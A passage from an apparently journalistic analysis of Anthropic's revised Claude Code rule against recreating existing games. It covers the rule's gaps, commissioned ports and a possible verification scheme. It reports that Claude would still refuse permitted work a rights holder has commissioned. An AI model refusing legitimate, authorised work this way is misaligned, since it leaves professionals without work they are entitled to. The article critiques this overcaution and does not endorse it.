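| Professionals have no exemption or way to verify themselves | Unanswered |
| AI makes small developers' games easy to clone | Partly answered: the ban on copying stays, but users may borrow mechanics more freely |

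The last row shows that the revision is worse for some of the people who welcomed the rule. Small developers often build a game around a single new mechanic, and Anthropic now says openly that users may name a game to borrow its mechanics, which is what Holmér's imitators took. The change is probably right because it brings the rule closer to copyright law, which leaves mechanics free for anyone to use. But it offers less to any independent developer who hoped Claude would protect an idea as well as artwork and code.

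Anthropic gave better notice the second time, but still not good notice. It announced the revision itself, but again through one employee's account on X. Anthropic's changelog lists dozens of additions and changes for 3 and 4 November, including a new warning about scheduled tasks, but none concerns games. The page collapses long lists of bug fixes, so an entry about games could be among those.

### Commissioned versions of existing games

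Commissioned work is the hardest case for the revised rule because the client wants what the rule forbids. Permission to mention a game as a reference does not help when the job is to build that game. As far as the reports show, Claude would still refuse the job for the same reason as before.

Osmani's first post justified the rule by pointing to the usage policy. In the second, according to 凤凰网, he said that Anthropic wanted to help developers create original work while protecting the intellectual property of those who had already made games. Refusing a programmer whom a publisher is paying to bring its wargame to computers fits poorly with that purpose, because the publisher is among those the rule is supposed to protect and it ordered the work.

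Anthropic may have left commissions out because people copying games could lie to get an exception that Claude granted on the user's word. That is presumably why the developer asked for a verification path.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work, but game developers have no equivalent. The cyber block messages mention the programme, so security researchers whose work Claude Code blocks can learn that it exists. On 9 November, Anthropic changed the sentence about the programme in those messages to match the wording on the Claude website, according to its changelog.

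The security programme would need some changes before it could work for games. Approval there depends mostly on the person, and a malware analyst who qualifies will probably still qualify months later, but permission to recreate a game applies to a particular title. A studio could hold a licence for one wargame and have no rights to the next, so confirming that its owner is a genuine professional would do little to establish which games it may recreate. Constantin reports that the developer asked for a path "for professionals", which doesn't specify whether Anthropic would check the business or its contracts.

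Checking contracts would be slow, and some clients would object to showing them to an AI company. It would be simpler for developers to declare for each project that the rights holder has agreed, and for Anthropic to act against the accounts of those who lie. Some people would abuse this, but a false declaration would leave a record, which Anthropic doesn't have when someone simply describes a copy as original. The declaration would also resemble the "clear authorization context" that Claude Code's instructions let users supply for security work. Anthropic has not said whether it considered either approach.

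None of this would necessarily let the wargame projects go ahead. If the clients own only boxed copies of the games, the developer could not honestly declare that the rights holder had agreed. A verification path would at least have revealed that problem in the first week.

### After 5 November

The press does not appear to have reported any new, detailed complaint about a wrongly refused game since the revision. This could mean that the new text works, or that reporters lost interest once Anthropic had responded. Osmani's repeated invitation also gave developers a reason to complain privately.

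On 9 November Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Code. The changelog entry lists the model's price and how much text it can handle, but not whether the game rule applies to it. Both of Osmani's posts were about Opus 5.5, though an earlier Fable model was already available in Claude Code when he wrote them, so the rule may have been a response to the model people were using most to build games. Anthropic could equally have extended the rule to the new model without announcing it, as it did when it first added the rule to Opus 5.5.

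The rule may affect more people even if Anthropic never extends it. In the 31 October changelog, Anthropic said it would remove the faster mode of an older model, Opus 4.8, at the end of November and advised users of that mode to move to Opus 5.5. Some of them were presumably making games and had never encountered the rule.

No other AI company appears to have announced a similar rule, although Parreno had expected others to follow. A rival could have added one without announcing it, as Anthropic did, and outsiders would then learn of it only when someone published the text or a developer complained.
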